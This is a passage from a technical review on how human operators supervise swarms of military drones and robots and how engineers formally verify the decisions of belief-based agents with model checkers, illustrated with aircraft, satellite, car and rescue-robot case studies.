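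No operator could read all this for every drone at once, but an interface can group the drones. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes CCAST, a system whose commander sees the swarm in virtual reality. Vehicles that share a tactic, such as surveying a building, appear as one group in the same shade, and the commander can direct the whole group at once. Pointing at a vehicle brings up its type, equipment, battery level and current tactic. This detail matters because a group can appear normal when one member has stopped working. Hunt and colleagues note that summaries such as heat maps can reduce workload, but that operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose faults.

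A timeline could have a row for each subteam, showing its past, current and expected tasks. An operator could then see when two subteams were due to enter the same narrow corridor at the same time. Forecasts can also appear on a map. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes a drone display that uses dark shading for ground the drone has covered, light shading for ground it has yet to cover, and no shading for ground it cannot reach on its remaining battery.

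With alerts by exception, the display draws attention to a drone only when something unusual happens. CCAST plays a sound when the swarm loses a vehicle, and a synthetic voice announces failed tactics. Somebody has to decide in advance what counts as unusual. The designers also need to combine alerts that share a cause, so that one jammed radio channel doesn't set off eight alarms.

Replay helps operators catch up on what they missed while looking elsewhere. It is even more useful for validation, because the simulator records what was true at each moment. An expert can compare this record with what each drone believed, whereas an operator in a real mission usually has only the drones' own reports.

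### One screen after a loss

Suppose eight drones are on their second pass, in four subteams that each have one radar drone and one camera drone. Subteam C still has to handle targets 5 and 6. Its radar drone, R3, sends the position of target 5 and then stops communicating. As in the German prototype, the other drones suspend the reconnaissance to rebuild the team. On an ordinary map, the operator would see one symbol disappear and six distant drones start circling for no apparent reason. A better screen might show the following after 40 seconds.

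| Part of the screen | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Alert | No contact with R3 for 40 seconds; last position near target 6; cause unknown |
| Shared goals | Team Maintenance not achieved; reconnaissance suspended until the team is rebuilt |
| Roles | Subteams A, B and D complete and circling; subteam C has only camera drone C3 |
| Allocation | Target 5 needs a photograph; target 6 needs a position and a photograph; no complete subteam has either |
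| Beliefs | Six drones believe R3 is lost; radar drone R4 believes it is flying (report 35 seconds old) |
| Next steps | C3 joins subteam B in two minutes; B then takes targets 5 and 6 |
| Departure from plan | Mission will end nine minutes late; radar drone R2 will land with 6 percent of its fuel instead of 15 |

The operator can see from the shared goals why the other drones are circling, and need not suspect a second threat. The age of R4's report also matters, because R4 may still disagree with the others or may have changed its belief since the report. An operator who saw only "R3 is flying" could not tell that the information might be out of date.

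Showing the next steps lets a domain expert challenge them. Subteam B is about to fly to target 6, near the place where R3 disappeared, and the expert might want it to approach from another direction or skip the target. The expert might also think 6 percent is too little fuel for landing. If the screen showed only the drones' current positions, the expert couldn't raise either objection until much later.

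### Experiments on agent transparency

Cha and colleagues, writing for the US Army's research laboratory, divide the information an agent can give people into three levels. The first covers what the agent is doing and planning, the second its reasons, and the third what it expects to happen and how uncertain those expectations are. They review two series of experiments that tested whether people do better with more of this information.

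The first series was about defending a coastal military base with unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles. Software recommended plan A and offered plan B as the alternative, and participants had two minutes per trial to choose. In three out of eight trials, plan B was better because of information the software lacked, such as a new weather or intelligence report. A participant who always accepted the recommendation would be right only 62.5 percent of the time, which made it possible to detect misplaced trust.

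In the second series, participants monitored a small simulated robot that accompanied an infantry squad.

| Experiment | Information compared | Performance or awareness | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base defence 1 | Plan; plan and reasons; both with predictions and uncertainty | Reasons improved choices; the rest had little further effect | No increase | Rose with predictions |
| Base defence 2 | Plan and reasons; with predictions; with predictions and uncertainty | Best choices with uncertainty | Not given | Not given |
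| Squad robot 1 | Status; status and reasons; both with predictions and uncertainty | No major difference in awareness | No major difference | Highest with status and reasons |
| Squad robot 2 | Goal; with reasons; with predictions; with uncertainty | Awareness highest with predictions; no such gain once uncertainty was added | No effect | Same pattern as awareness |
| Squad robot 3 | Less or more explanation; reliable or unreliable robot | No difference | No difference | Fell after errors |

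In the first experiment on base defence, predictions made participants trust the software more but hardly improved their choices. An operator with such a display might therefore accept a bad plan more readily.

Showing uncertainty helped people who had time to compare two plans, especially when the display explained what the software was unsure about. It did not help those who had to check a robot at a glance. Cha and colleagues attribute the difference to time pressure. They also describe an earlier experiment by Richelle Finger and Ann Bisantz, in which people had to decide whether blurred icons represented friends or enemies. Participants did better when the blurring alone indicated the uncertainty than when the display added probabilities.

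In the third experiment with the squad robot, it sometimes misinterpreted the soldiers' actions. When they crawled under an obstacle, for example, it concluded that they were under fire and began evasive manoeuvres. After seeing such errors, participants rated the robot as less reliable even while it was working correctly, although this effect faded. They also became less confident in their own ability to judge the robot. The lack of other effects may not mean much, because the task required very little effort.

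Cha and colleagues report which displays did better but not the participants' accuracy rates, so the size of the gains is unclear. The participants came from universities rather than military units, and they dealt with only one planning program or one robot. The experiments support showing an agent's reasons but did not test whether people can spot disagreements among eight agents.

### One commander and a hundred robots

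The US defence research agency DARPA tested much larger groups in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. Its teams took swarms of air and ground robots to military training towns, where printed tags and radio beacons represented enemies, explosives and intelligence. The final exercise took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

CCAST was one of the systems in that exercise, and Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 different robots. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, largely from wearable sensors. It classified 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that workload often crossed the threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time.

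This does not show that any trained operator could do the same, because the only two commanders had both helped develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. The researchers had trained the workload algorithm on a different supervision task, and they estimated visual workload from a model instead of measuring it. Moderate workload also doesn't prove awareness, since a commander who hasn't noticed a problem may have little to do.

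The commanders requested tactics instead of steering each vehicle. In Oregon State University's account of the research, Adams compares them to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments. The team had prepared and simulated the mission plan beforehand. When a commander requested a tactic without naming vehicles, software could choose nearby ones with suitable equipment. Drones returned to the launch area on their own when they finished.

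Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier research had found that workload rose with the number of ground robots. According to ZME Science, the overload at Fort Campbell often came more from having to create new tactics or reconsider who should do what than from the number of robots. If so, a commander's workload depends largely on how many decisions the robots leave to people.

In Germany, Brüggenwirth and colleagues also report severe problems when helicopter crews had to guide drones from one waypoint to the next instead of giving them tasks. But operators sometimes need detailed control when the automation fails. *Variable Automationsgrade in der UAV-Missionsführung* (Rudnick, 2024) tests a compromise in which the operator gives the system a task and can then edit the plan it produces, down to individual waypoints. In a flight experiment with one real drone, this guided access led to better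 mission performance than free access to every control, partly because the system could help prevent mistakes.

The team behind RISE, the other large system at Fort Campbell, brought 274 robots and divided the work among more people. A commander made the decisions, an operator entered them, and a health engineer worked alongside on a similar system, while eight or nine others helped in the field. For one mission, the operator set the available robots in motion with nine tactics and 14 shapes drawn on a map. But errors in the ground robots' sensors and positioning mostly limited the team to deployment and reconnaissance, so the exercise gave much less evidence about coordinated assaults.

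In another approach, described in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the user marks areas of interest on a tablet instead of assigning tasks to individual robots. Each robot then moves so that the swarm as a whole divides its time according to those priorities. An operator could judge the result by comparing a map of the requested coverage with a map of the actual coverage, whatever the size of the swarm. The developers used the system at an OFFSET exercise but had not yet tested how much mental effort it saved.

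In a 2026 study of what happens when a swarm changes size, Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. After the number of drones fell by two, they tended to report the same or a higher workload than when the number had stayed constant. This effect disappeared with changes of eight or more, which the researchers suspect caused a mental reset. Small changes made little difference to accuracy, but large increases reduced it.

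An operator who loses one drone may therefore get no immediate relief while the rest of the team regroups. The effects were modest, though, and the participants were volunteers recruited online. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of this monitoring, leaving operators to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

### Tasking a swarm and validating it

Since 2008, designers have shifted the operator's attention from individual drones to groups and tactics, and have automated more of the work between commands. We can't tell from OFFSET which explanation for the six-drone limit was right, because its teams changed both the interface and the way people controlled the robots. A CCAST commander could request a survey of a building without following how the software chose the vehicles, but in the German missions the operator was supposed to evaluate the allocation as part of the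 behaviour.

The OFFSET commanders mainly assigned tasks to the swarm. They could see whether a survey produced useful information and change the next tactic if it didn't. But a successful survey does not show that the software chose the right vehicles, or that those vehicles would have responded safely to a different threat. The CCAST commanders had also helped to build the system, so they were poorly placed to validate it independently.

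Field use can still reveal what people need. RISE's drones originally landed at any clear spot when their batteries ran low. Before the final exercise, the team decided to have them return to a chosen recovery point instead, to make work in the field easier. The developers wrote the change and tested it in simulation within two hours, then used it with more than 70 drones the same day. That was enough time to confirm the drones went to the right place, but hardly enough to explore what might happen if many of them had to land there in strong wind.

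### What watching cannot establish

Even a perfect display helps only with the missions people watch. One expert working 40 hours a week would need seven and a half weeks to watch 300 one-hour missions. Three million missions would take about 1,500 working years, or 150 years at ten times normal speed. Experts can concentrate on missions that automatic checks have flagged, but those checks cover only problems somebody has already thought of. Adding some randomly chosen missions would give the experts a chance to notice other problems.

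A display sometimes has to leave out information that an operator may need. CCAST's scenes were too crowded to show everything, so commanders could hide whole classes of objects, but a hidden object might explain why a group had stopped.

Other omissions are accidental. RISE's virtual model of Fort Campbell did not include the site's trees, so the operator had to mark them by hand to keep the route planner from sending robots through them. The RISE operator worked from a rooftop at the site, but CCAST's commanders had no direct view of the town or the robots. Someone in their position could easily have approved a route through a tree missing from the map.

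## Proving properties of the agents' decisions

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Matt Webster and their colleagues developed a method for proving that the agent controlling a robot never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. This doesn't prove that the robot never does harm, because the agent's beliefs may be wrong. For example, engineers can try to prove that the agent never chooses a route it believes to be blocked, but the robot could still drive into a tree that is missing from its map.

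### Replacing facts with beliefs

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, write this change in temporal logic, which adds □ ("at all future moments") and ◇ ("at some future moment") to ordinary logic. To show that nothing bad ever happens, an engineer would have to prove

□¬bad

for the robot and its surroundings together. This requires a model of the sensors, the weather, the terrain and everyone nearby, and such a model contains assumptions that its users may never see. With B for "the agent believes", Dennis and colleagues instead prove

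□B ¬bad

In the same way, ◇good ("something good eventually happens") becomes ◇B good. These proofs cover the agent's finite set of choices, but not the effects of those choices on the world, which are usually infinite in number.

Dennis and colleagues paraphrase the formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is a weaker requirement than the formula itself. A drone whose missile-warning receiver has failed may have no belief about missiles. It satisfies the paraphrase because it never believes that it is in danger, but it violates the formula because it doesn't believe that it is safe either. Engineers therefore have to decide what an agent may do when it doesn't know whether it is safe.

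### An obstacle and a path

Dennis's later overview, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, uses the example of a robot with two plans:

- If you believe there is an obstacle, stop.
- If you believe there is a path, follow it.

Other software turns sensor data into these beliefs, and a control system carries out the agent's command. The engineer wants to prove that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop. With A for the agent's latest action, this can be written as

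□(B obstacle ⇒ ◇A stop)

There are four combinations of beliefs, and the result depends on which plan the developer gave priority.

| Believes there is an obstacle | Believes there is a path | If stopping has priority | If the path has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Yes | No | Stops | Stops |
| No | Yes | Follows the path | Follows the path |
| Yes | Yes | Stops | Follows the path |

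With the wrong priority, the robot behaves correctly in three cases and heads for the obstacle in the fourth. A tester who tried each belief separately would miss the fault. Dennis reports that the method typically finds errors like this, where developers have not correctly specified what the agent should do when several things happen at once.

The formula sets no deadline for stopping. If the robot lost sight of the path after ten seconds, it would stop, and that run would satisfy the formula even if the robot had already hit the obstacle. A model checker would still find the fault, because it would also examine a run in which both beliefs persist and the robot never stops. A stricter property would forbid the agent from choosing the path while it believes there is an obstacle.

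### Running the agent inside a model checker

Real agents have more beliefs and act many times, so engineers need software to go through the cases. The method works roughly as follows.

1. Engineers separate the agent from control and sensing. The agent receives facts such as "thruster x is broken", not pressure readings.
2. They list every fact and message that the agent can receive.
3. They replace the outside world with a small program that supplies a random combination of these inputs each time the agent acts.
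4. They run the agent's program inside the model checker. Wherever the small program makes a random choice, the checker tries every possible result, returning to the saved state each time.
5. If a run violates the property, the checker reports it as a counterexample. For the robot above, the engineers would see both beliefs arrive, both plans become usable and the agent choose the path.

Dennis and colleagues use Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which extends a NASA model checker for Java programs. AJPF runs agents written in the BDI language Gwendolen and can look up their beliefs, goals, intentions and actions at every step. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation, but does so beforehand, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

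Winikoff and Cranefield counted trillions of paths through a small BDI program. A model checker does not have to follow every path, because it does not explore the same state twice. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions ten times in a row, and each time both actions lead to the same next state. There are 1,024 paths but only 11 states, counting the one before the first choice and the one after each choice. The saving shrinks if the agent stores a record of which actions it took, because states with different records count as different states.

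To limit the search, Dennis and colleagues let the inputs change only when the agent acts, as if reasoning took no time. For a drone, this would leave out cases where a missile warning arrives while the agent is still deciding.

### Rescue robots, satellites and cars

In Dennis and colleagues' simplest case study, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. AJPF proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. AJPF also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square.

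To prove that the robot actually finds the person, the researchers added three assumptions: the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, the robot is where it believes it is, and the person does not move. A theorem prover then derived the conclusion automatically. If the person can move, the proof fails because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

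The satellite study was a harder test because the developers had not written the program with verification in mind. They had already tested it on a physical rig and in simulations with deliberate hardware failures. Model checking still revealed situations that the agent did not handle, such as a report of a newly broken thruster after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster that broke again. The developers added plans for these cases.

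| Property of the satellite agents | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If planning and flying succeed, a satellite eventually believes it is holding its position (no failures) | 33 | 10 s |
| If planning succeeds, it eventually believes this or believes a thruster is broken (three thrusters can fail) | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| It eventually believes it is holding its position if planning, flying and repairs succeed (one thruster can fail) | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
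| If all four satellites respond, the leader eventually believes they are in line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The leader never believes it has given one satellite two positions | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| A satellite reports that it is in position only if it believes it is | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| If all four respond, the leader always follows a square formation with a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The times come from a dual-core laptop. A faster computer would reduce them but not the number of states, which rose about 500-fold between the first two rows, mainly because thrusters could fail. When the researchers tried to add the conditions for all three thrusters to the repair property, the model became too large to build in a reasonable time. They left thruster failures out of the team checks, so the results do not cover a team whose members break down, which is a central problem for the reconnaissance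 drones.

In the third study, AJPF proved that a car's cruise control accelerates only if it believes the car is a safe distance from the one ahead, and changes lanes only if it believes doing so is safe. Loos and colleagues had already used the equations of motion to prove that cars obeying such limits do not collide. Together, the proofs connect the agent's choices to physical safety, as long as the software correctly works out what is safe.

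### Three Rules of the Air

In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, checked a model of an unmanned aircraft's decisions against part of Britain's Rules of the Air. These regulations run to about 15,000 words, and many passages are ambiguous or depend on what another pilot is likely to do. The researchers chose three fairly clear rules:

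- Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

They first built a simple agent that reacted to events by fixed rules. The model checker SPIN verified each property in milliseconds. They then wrote a BDI agent with 44 plans, for which the first rule became

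□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

This agent also satisfied all three rules, but AJPF needed minutes or hours. Webster and colleagues give no exact times or state counts.

To test the check, the researchers deliberately removed the priority the agent gives to avoiding an approaching aircraft over correcting its course. The agent then turned right to avoid the other aircraft and left to correct its course. AJPF found the fault when it checked the first rule. This shows that the method can detect a known type of mistake, but the satellite study is stronger evidence because nobody had introduced its faults on purpose.

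The first two rules can conflict near an aerodrome. In the formula for SPIN, the left-turn rule does not apply when another aircraft is approaching, but the published BDI version has no such exception. An agent cannot satisfy both BDI formulas if it believes at the same time that an aircraft is approaching, that it must change heading and that it is near an aerodrome, unless it also believes that someone has told it otherwise. The agent may avoid this combination of beliefs by dealing with the approaching aircraft first, but a reviewer would have to read the program to find out.

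A good pilot sometimes breaks a rule to stay safe. For example, if the other aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would make a collision more likely. Webster and colleagues therefore gave the agent beliefs about the other aircraft's intention. The improved agent no longer satisfied the original rule, so they replaced the rule with separate properties for an intention to turn left, an intention to turn right and an unknown intention, all of which the agent satisfied. An authority that wanted the agent to decide like a licensed pilot would still have to judge whether the new properties were right. The agent could also mistake the other aircraft's intention, because a gust can make a wing drop too.

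### Translating a Soar agent into nuXmv

AJPF runs the agent's own program, but engineers can instead translate the agent into the language of an existing model checker. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) does this with a Soar agent that acts as copilot of an air taxi. In one scenario, the agent detects that the satellite position disagrees with two other sensors and warns the pilot, who decides whether to stop using the satellite position. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad and the agent suggests another landing site.

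The researchers first modelled the pilot and copilot together. They proved that the team would have properties such as "if the pilot disagrees that the active sensor is unreliable, the active sensor does not change", provided that both members met their own requirements. For example, the pilot had to respond to warnings. The researchers then had to show that the Soar program met the copilot's requirements.

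To prove properties of the agents' decisions, the researchers wrote a program that translates Soar rules into the language of the model checker nuXmv. For example, one rule proposes the takeoff action if the agent is in its takeoff state, the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9. The translator collects the variables, works out their types and starting values, and turns the rule's conditions into a case in a table of transitions. The resulting model alternates between selecting a rule and applying it, as Soar does. The translator distinguishes only between rules with and without priority, so it cannot reproduce a finer ranking.

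Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran 24 queries for the sensor scenario and 26 for the landing. They report between 6 and 140 steps per query, but no state counts or times. The project as a whole uncovered nine errors:

| Where the error was | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the agent | 5 | No rule covered a throttle setting of exactly 0.9, and the throttle rose above its maximum |
| Translation | 2 | The translator declared some decimal variables as whole numbers |
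| Requirements for the agent | 1 | Misplaced brackets affected the choice of recommended sensor |
| Assumed behaviour of the pilot | 1 | The pilot selected a landing option one step too late |

The translation errors are the most worrying for anyone relying on the proofs. After one incorrect type declaration, nuXmv proved every property, including those that should have failed. This can happen when a model contradicts itself and has no possible runs, because every statement about all runs is then true. The researchers noticed the error because they knew some of the properties were false. A team that tested only properties it expected to hold could have mistaken this for success.

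Checking such deliberately false properties is an easy way to test the translation. Engineers could also plant faults in the Soar program and see whether nuXmv finds them, or run the Soar program and its translation on the same inputs and compare the results step by step. These tests cover only some cases, so they cannot show that the translator is right for every program. That would require proving the translator correct, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not do.

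They also had to restrict the inputs. Without a description of how the aircraft behaves, nuXmv produced counterexamples in which the altitude stayed at zero at full throttle, or a faulty sensor recovered before the agent had diagnosed it. Engineers can reasonably exclude the first case, but a satellite signal can recover in a real flight, so excluding the second may hide a fault.

AJPF avoids the translation, but the proof may still not hold for the aircraft. Webster and colleagues warn that a Gwendolen model of the aircraft's program may be inaccurate if that program is written in another language. The engineers also have to trust the software that interprets the agent's program.

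Soar's *Publications* page lists several follow-ups by Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and others. Those from 2025 cover agents that learn and formal verification within the Common Model of Cognition, a proposed framework for cognitive architectures. In 2026 they added a translation from Soar to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and a method for reasoning about system architectures that contain cognitive models. Each new translator needs the same kind of checks, because a wrong probability is harder to spot than a false property that the model checker accepts.

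### When the beliefs are false

A proof about an agent's beliefs still holds when those beliefs are wrong. Suppose a drone's image classifier misses 2 percent of missile units, with independent errors. Even if AJPF proved that the drone never approaches a target it believes to be defended, the drone would still have a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of approaching at least one of 50 defended targets.

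The cruise-control study contains a less obvious example. The safe-distance formula printed by Dennis and colleagues leaves out how far the car travels at its current speed before it reacts. For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and can both brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car behind takes one second to react and might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that time. Under the printed formula, any gap over 1.4 metres counts as safe, but the car needs 43.4 metres. The omission may be only a misprint, but if a programmer copied the formula into the software, AJPF would still correctly prove that the car accelerates only when it believes it is safe.

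With this method, engineers can prove that the agent decides correctly given its beliefs, and list the assumptions about the sensors that must hold for those decisions to be safe. Other engineers can then test the sensors, and a monitor can check some of the assumptions during operation.

Assuming perfect sensors is unrealistic, so Dennis and colleagues want to prove statements with probabilities. Their example is that if sensor data are correct 98 percent of the time and actions succeed 98 percent of the time, then 97 percent of the time the agent never believes it has reached a bad state. They had begun to connect AJPF to PRISM to prove such statements. Even these proofs would cover only the agent's beliefs, and the probability would depend on whether the errors were independent.

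### When a property is missing or wrong

A car that never moves satisfies the rule that it accelerates only when it believes this is safe, so engineers also have to prove that the car makes progress, for example that it eventually reaches the speed limit if the road stays clear. If they leave out such a property, the model checker will not detect the omission.

Engineers can also write a different property from the one they intend. According to Dennis and colleagues, the leader of the satellites never believes it has given one satellite two positions. But their printed formula for a satellite on the left only rules out its also being in the middle *and* on the right. The formula should have "or" instead of "and", because a leader that assigned a satellite to just the left and the middle would pass.

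Some of the formulas that Bhattacharyya and colleagues list for abnormal situations have a similar weakness. They require "if p comes next, then q" at some moment, not at every moment. A run therefore satisfies them once there is a moment when p does not come next, whatever the agent does afterwards. Engineers can test for such mistakes by planting a fault that should violate the property.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can compare them with the requirements. Domain experts could then question the properties that engineers have written and go through the goal hierarchy to find missing ones. In the German prototype, for example, the drones must maintain the team while they search. Engineers could write this as the property that the drones never continue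 the search while they believe that the team is incomplete. If the developers had confused ALWAYS with BEFORE, a counterexample would show the drones continuing to search after a loss.

### More inputs and more agents

Every additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations that the checker has to try each time the agent acts. The cruise control has four such inputs: whether accelerating is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. These give 16 combinations, while 20 inputs would give more than a million.

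Assumptions can reduce the number of states that AJPF must explore. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Dennis reports a check that the car, once it has believed that accelerating is safe, will always eventually believe that accelerating is safe or that it is braking. With all 16 combinations allowed, AJPF needed 4,906 states and 32 minutes 17 seconds. The researchers then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when this is safe. This left 10 combinations, and AJPF needed 1,677 states and 8 minutes 22 seconds. But the proof no longer covers a driver who presses both pedals or a faulty sensor that reports both.

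Adding agents multiplies the number of states to check. In the satellite study, checking one property of the leader required 1,381 states, and checking another property of a follower required 472. A leader and four such followers, checked as one system, could have up to 1,381 · 472⁴, or about 69 trillion, combinations of states. Many could never occur, but model checking would still have to rule them out. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) warns that this growth can make model checking as intractable as thorough testing.

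Dennis and colleagues therefore check each agent separately and combine the results by logic. In their rescue example, one robot searches for people and another lifts rubble. The argument has three parts:

1. If the searcher believes it has found a person, it eventually believes it has sent the lifter a message. AJPF proves this for the searcher alone.
2. If the searcher believes it has sent a message, the lifter eventually believes it has received it. This is an assumption about the radio.
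3. If the lifter believes it has received the message, it eventually believes that the person is free. AJPF proves this for the lifter alone.

Therefore, if the searcher believes it has found a person, the lifter eventually believes that the person is free. The computation needed for model checking adds up across the agents instead of multiplying, and robots with the same program and inputs need only one check between them.

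The assumption about the radio must be strong enough for the task. In the earlier late-acceptance example, the radar drone's message "eventually" arrives, but only after the camera drone has left to join another subteam. AJPF's property language has no clock, so it cannot express a deadline.

The researchers used a second model checker, UPPAAL, which can represent time, to help verify a convoy of cars that join and leave while driving. With AJPF, they proved that a car never starts to join unless it believes the leader has agreed. With UPPAAL and simplified agents, they proved that if a car receives the leader's agreement, the car behind the gap has already increased its distance from the car in front. Dennis concludes from these results that no car starts to join before there is room. This conclusion also requires that a car believes it has received an agreement only when it has.

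An enemy could attack this link by sending the drones a false message. Dennis and colleagues explicitly leave malicious agents and corrupted messages out of the satellite study. Engineers could include false messages among the random inputs, but many useful properties would then fail, and the engineers would have to prove that the drones can recognise genuine messages.

Larger groups often need other methods. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell et al., 2019) surveys work that includes a proof method for three robots carrying an object together and several probabilistic models of robot swarms collecting objects. If robots are interchangeable, a model can count how many are in each state without tracking which ones. Twelve robots with five states each have about 244 million combinations of states, but only 1,820 different sets of counts.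 Six radar drones and six camera drones, counted separately, would have 44,100. Such a model could show that enough radar drones are free, but not whether a particular camera drone has the right partner.

*Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* proposes using tools such as Coq, Isabelle and Lean, in which a person develops a proof and the computer checks each step. An engineer could try to prove that a correct team remains correct when one more drone joins, which would cover teams of every size. Such a proof usually takes far more skilled work than model checking, and the engineer would still have to specify how the drones communicate.

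### Learned components

A model checker can explore an agent's plans, but a neural network or language model has too many internal states to explore in the same way. Engineers can instead treat it as another unpredictable input. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems whose formal model contains a language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", meaning that the checker allows for any answer the language model could give. Suppose a language model proposes routes for a drone and fixed rules decide whether to accept them. Engineers could try to prove that, whatever the language model proposes, the drone never adopts a route that it believes enters a closed sector.

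They would first have to reduce the model's text to a limited set of facts, such as which sectors the route crosses. If the software that does this misses a sector, the drone may fly through it even though the proof still holds.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* also describes probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state. For a learned component, the probabilities used in the calculation usually come from trials, so the result is only as reliable as those trials, even if the calculation is exact.

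Learned rules are easier to check if they are symbolic. In *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues describe a Soar agent that learns before the flight how best to work through a pilot's checklist. Engineers verify the new rules in UPPAAL before the agent uses them in the aircraft. An agent that learned new rules in flight would have to wait for each check, which could take an hour or more for a single property with AJPF.

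Engineers can also keep the part that needs a proof small. *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses a BDI agent as a robot's safety function and checks its decisions with AJPF. It also uses Dafny, a programming language with built-in tools for proving that code meets its specification. A drone could have a similar agent whose only job was to order the drone to turn back when the agent believed a missile unit was near. Engineers could check such an agent far more thoroughly than a whole mission program. But if the agent relied on the same image classifier as the rest of the drone, both could miss the same launcher.

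## Joining proof, simulation and monitoring in operation

A proof about an agent's decisions covers every case in a model of its surroundings, but the model may leave something out. A simulator can represent the surroundings in more detail, but developers can run only a sample of missions in it. Developers find out only in operation whether the real surroundings behave as they assumed. For example, both methods could miss the radar drone's late acceptance, but a program on the camera drone that timed each reply would detect the delay the first time it happened.

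### One manoeuvre in a model checker and a flight simulator

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), Webster, Cameron and colleagues used proof and simulation to correct each other. They built a virtual unmanned aircraft in which a BDI agent makes the decisions, such as when to taxi or avoid another aircraft, while a route planner and a flight control system work out the details. They wrote 23 formal properties for the agent. Some come from Britain's Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about airmanship, meaning what a competent pilot does even where no rule requires it.

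For most of the properties, AJPF gave the agent random messages from the aircraft's instruments, as in the 2011 study. Three rules about collisions, including the one about turning right, became the same property: if the agent believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it eventually switches to its avoidance phase. Whether the aircraft then turns right, and far enough, depends on the planner and the flight controls, whose correctness is assumed in the proof.

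This model also contains no distances, so AJPF could not use it to check that the aircraft stays at least 500 feet from others. The researchers therefore built a second model with positions, headings and speeds, based on a manoeuvre they had recorded in a flight simulator. Another aircraft approaches head-on and the sensor detects it at 20,000 feet. The agent orders a right turn, then a left turn back towards its route once the other aircraft is out of range. The model gives the agent the belief "separation unsafe" whenever the distance falls below 500 feet, and the property is

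□¬B separationUnsafe

AJPF checked this property for sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, or 1,001 cases. It held in all of them, but the model and the flight simulator gave different minimum distances between the two aircraft.

| Version of the manoeuvre | Smallest separation with a sensor range of 20,000 feet |
|---|---|
| First model, with instant turns | 1,129 feet |
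| Flight simulator | 820 feet |
| Revised model, with gradual turns | 929 feet |

In the first model, the aircraft changed its heading by 10.6 degrees instantly. In the simulator it turned at 0.83 degrees per second, so the same turn would take about 13 seconds. The researchers added this turn rate to the model and ran AJPF again for all sensor ranges, and the property still held. They suggest that the remaining difference of 109 feet may come from the time an aircraft needs to roll into a turn, which the model still leaves out.

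Both models err in the dangerous direction, because they put the aircraft further apart than the simulator does. If the rule had required 900 feet, the revised model would have satisfied it at this sensor range, but the simulated aircraft would have broken it. A limit of 500 feet leaves room for an error of this size. But Webster and colleagues give the simulator's result only for the longest sensor range, and a shorter range leaves less room. If the separation in the first model shrinks in proportion to the range, and the simulator's separation is still 309 feet smaller, the aircraft would pass about 630 feet apart at a range of 16,700 feet.

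The simulator also simplifies reality. Its sensor was a placeholder that detected any aircraft within range, whether or not it was on a collision course, and the scenario had a single intruder that never changed course or altitude. Test flights could correct the simulator's figure of 820 feet, just as the simulator corrected the model's figure of 1,129 feet.

A more detailed model can also cover fewer of the agent's choices. In the simple model, a single yes-or-no input represents all the collision sensor's possible outputs, and AJPF tries both values. In the detailed model, AJPF follows one flight for each sensor range. If the other aircraft never came near, AJPF would not reach the agent's avoidance plans. Webster and colleagues therefore suggest using several models with different levels of detail.

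### An error that the simulated flights missed

Model checking also revealed an error that simulation had not. After running simulated flights, the researchers checked whether the agent eventually deletes every belief it forms about its fuel level. AJPF found a violation after 28 states, in 5 minutes 41 seconds. The agent requested its fuel level at three points in the flight but deleted the answer at only two. It kept the figure from before take-off, so it could later hold two different figures and approve a route for which it had too little fuel.

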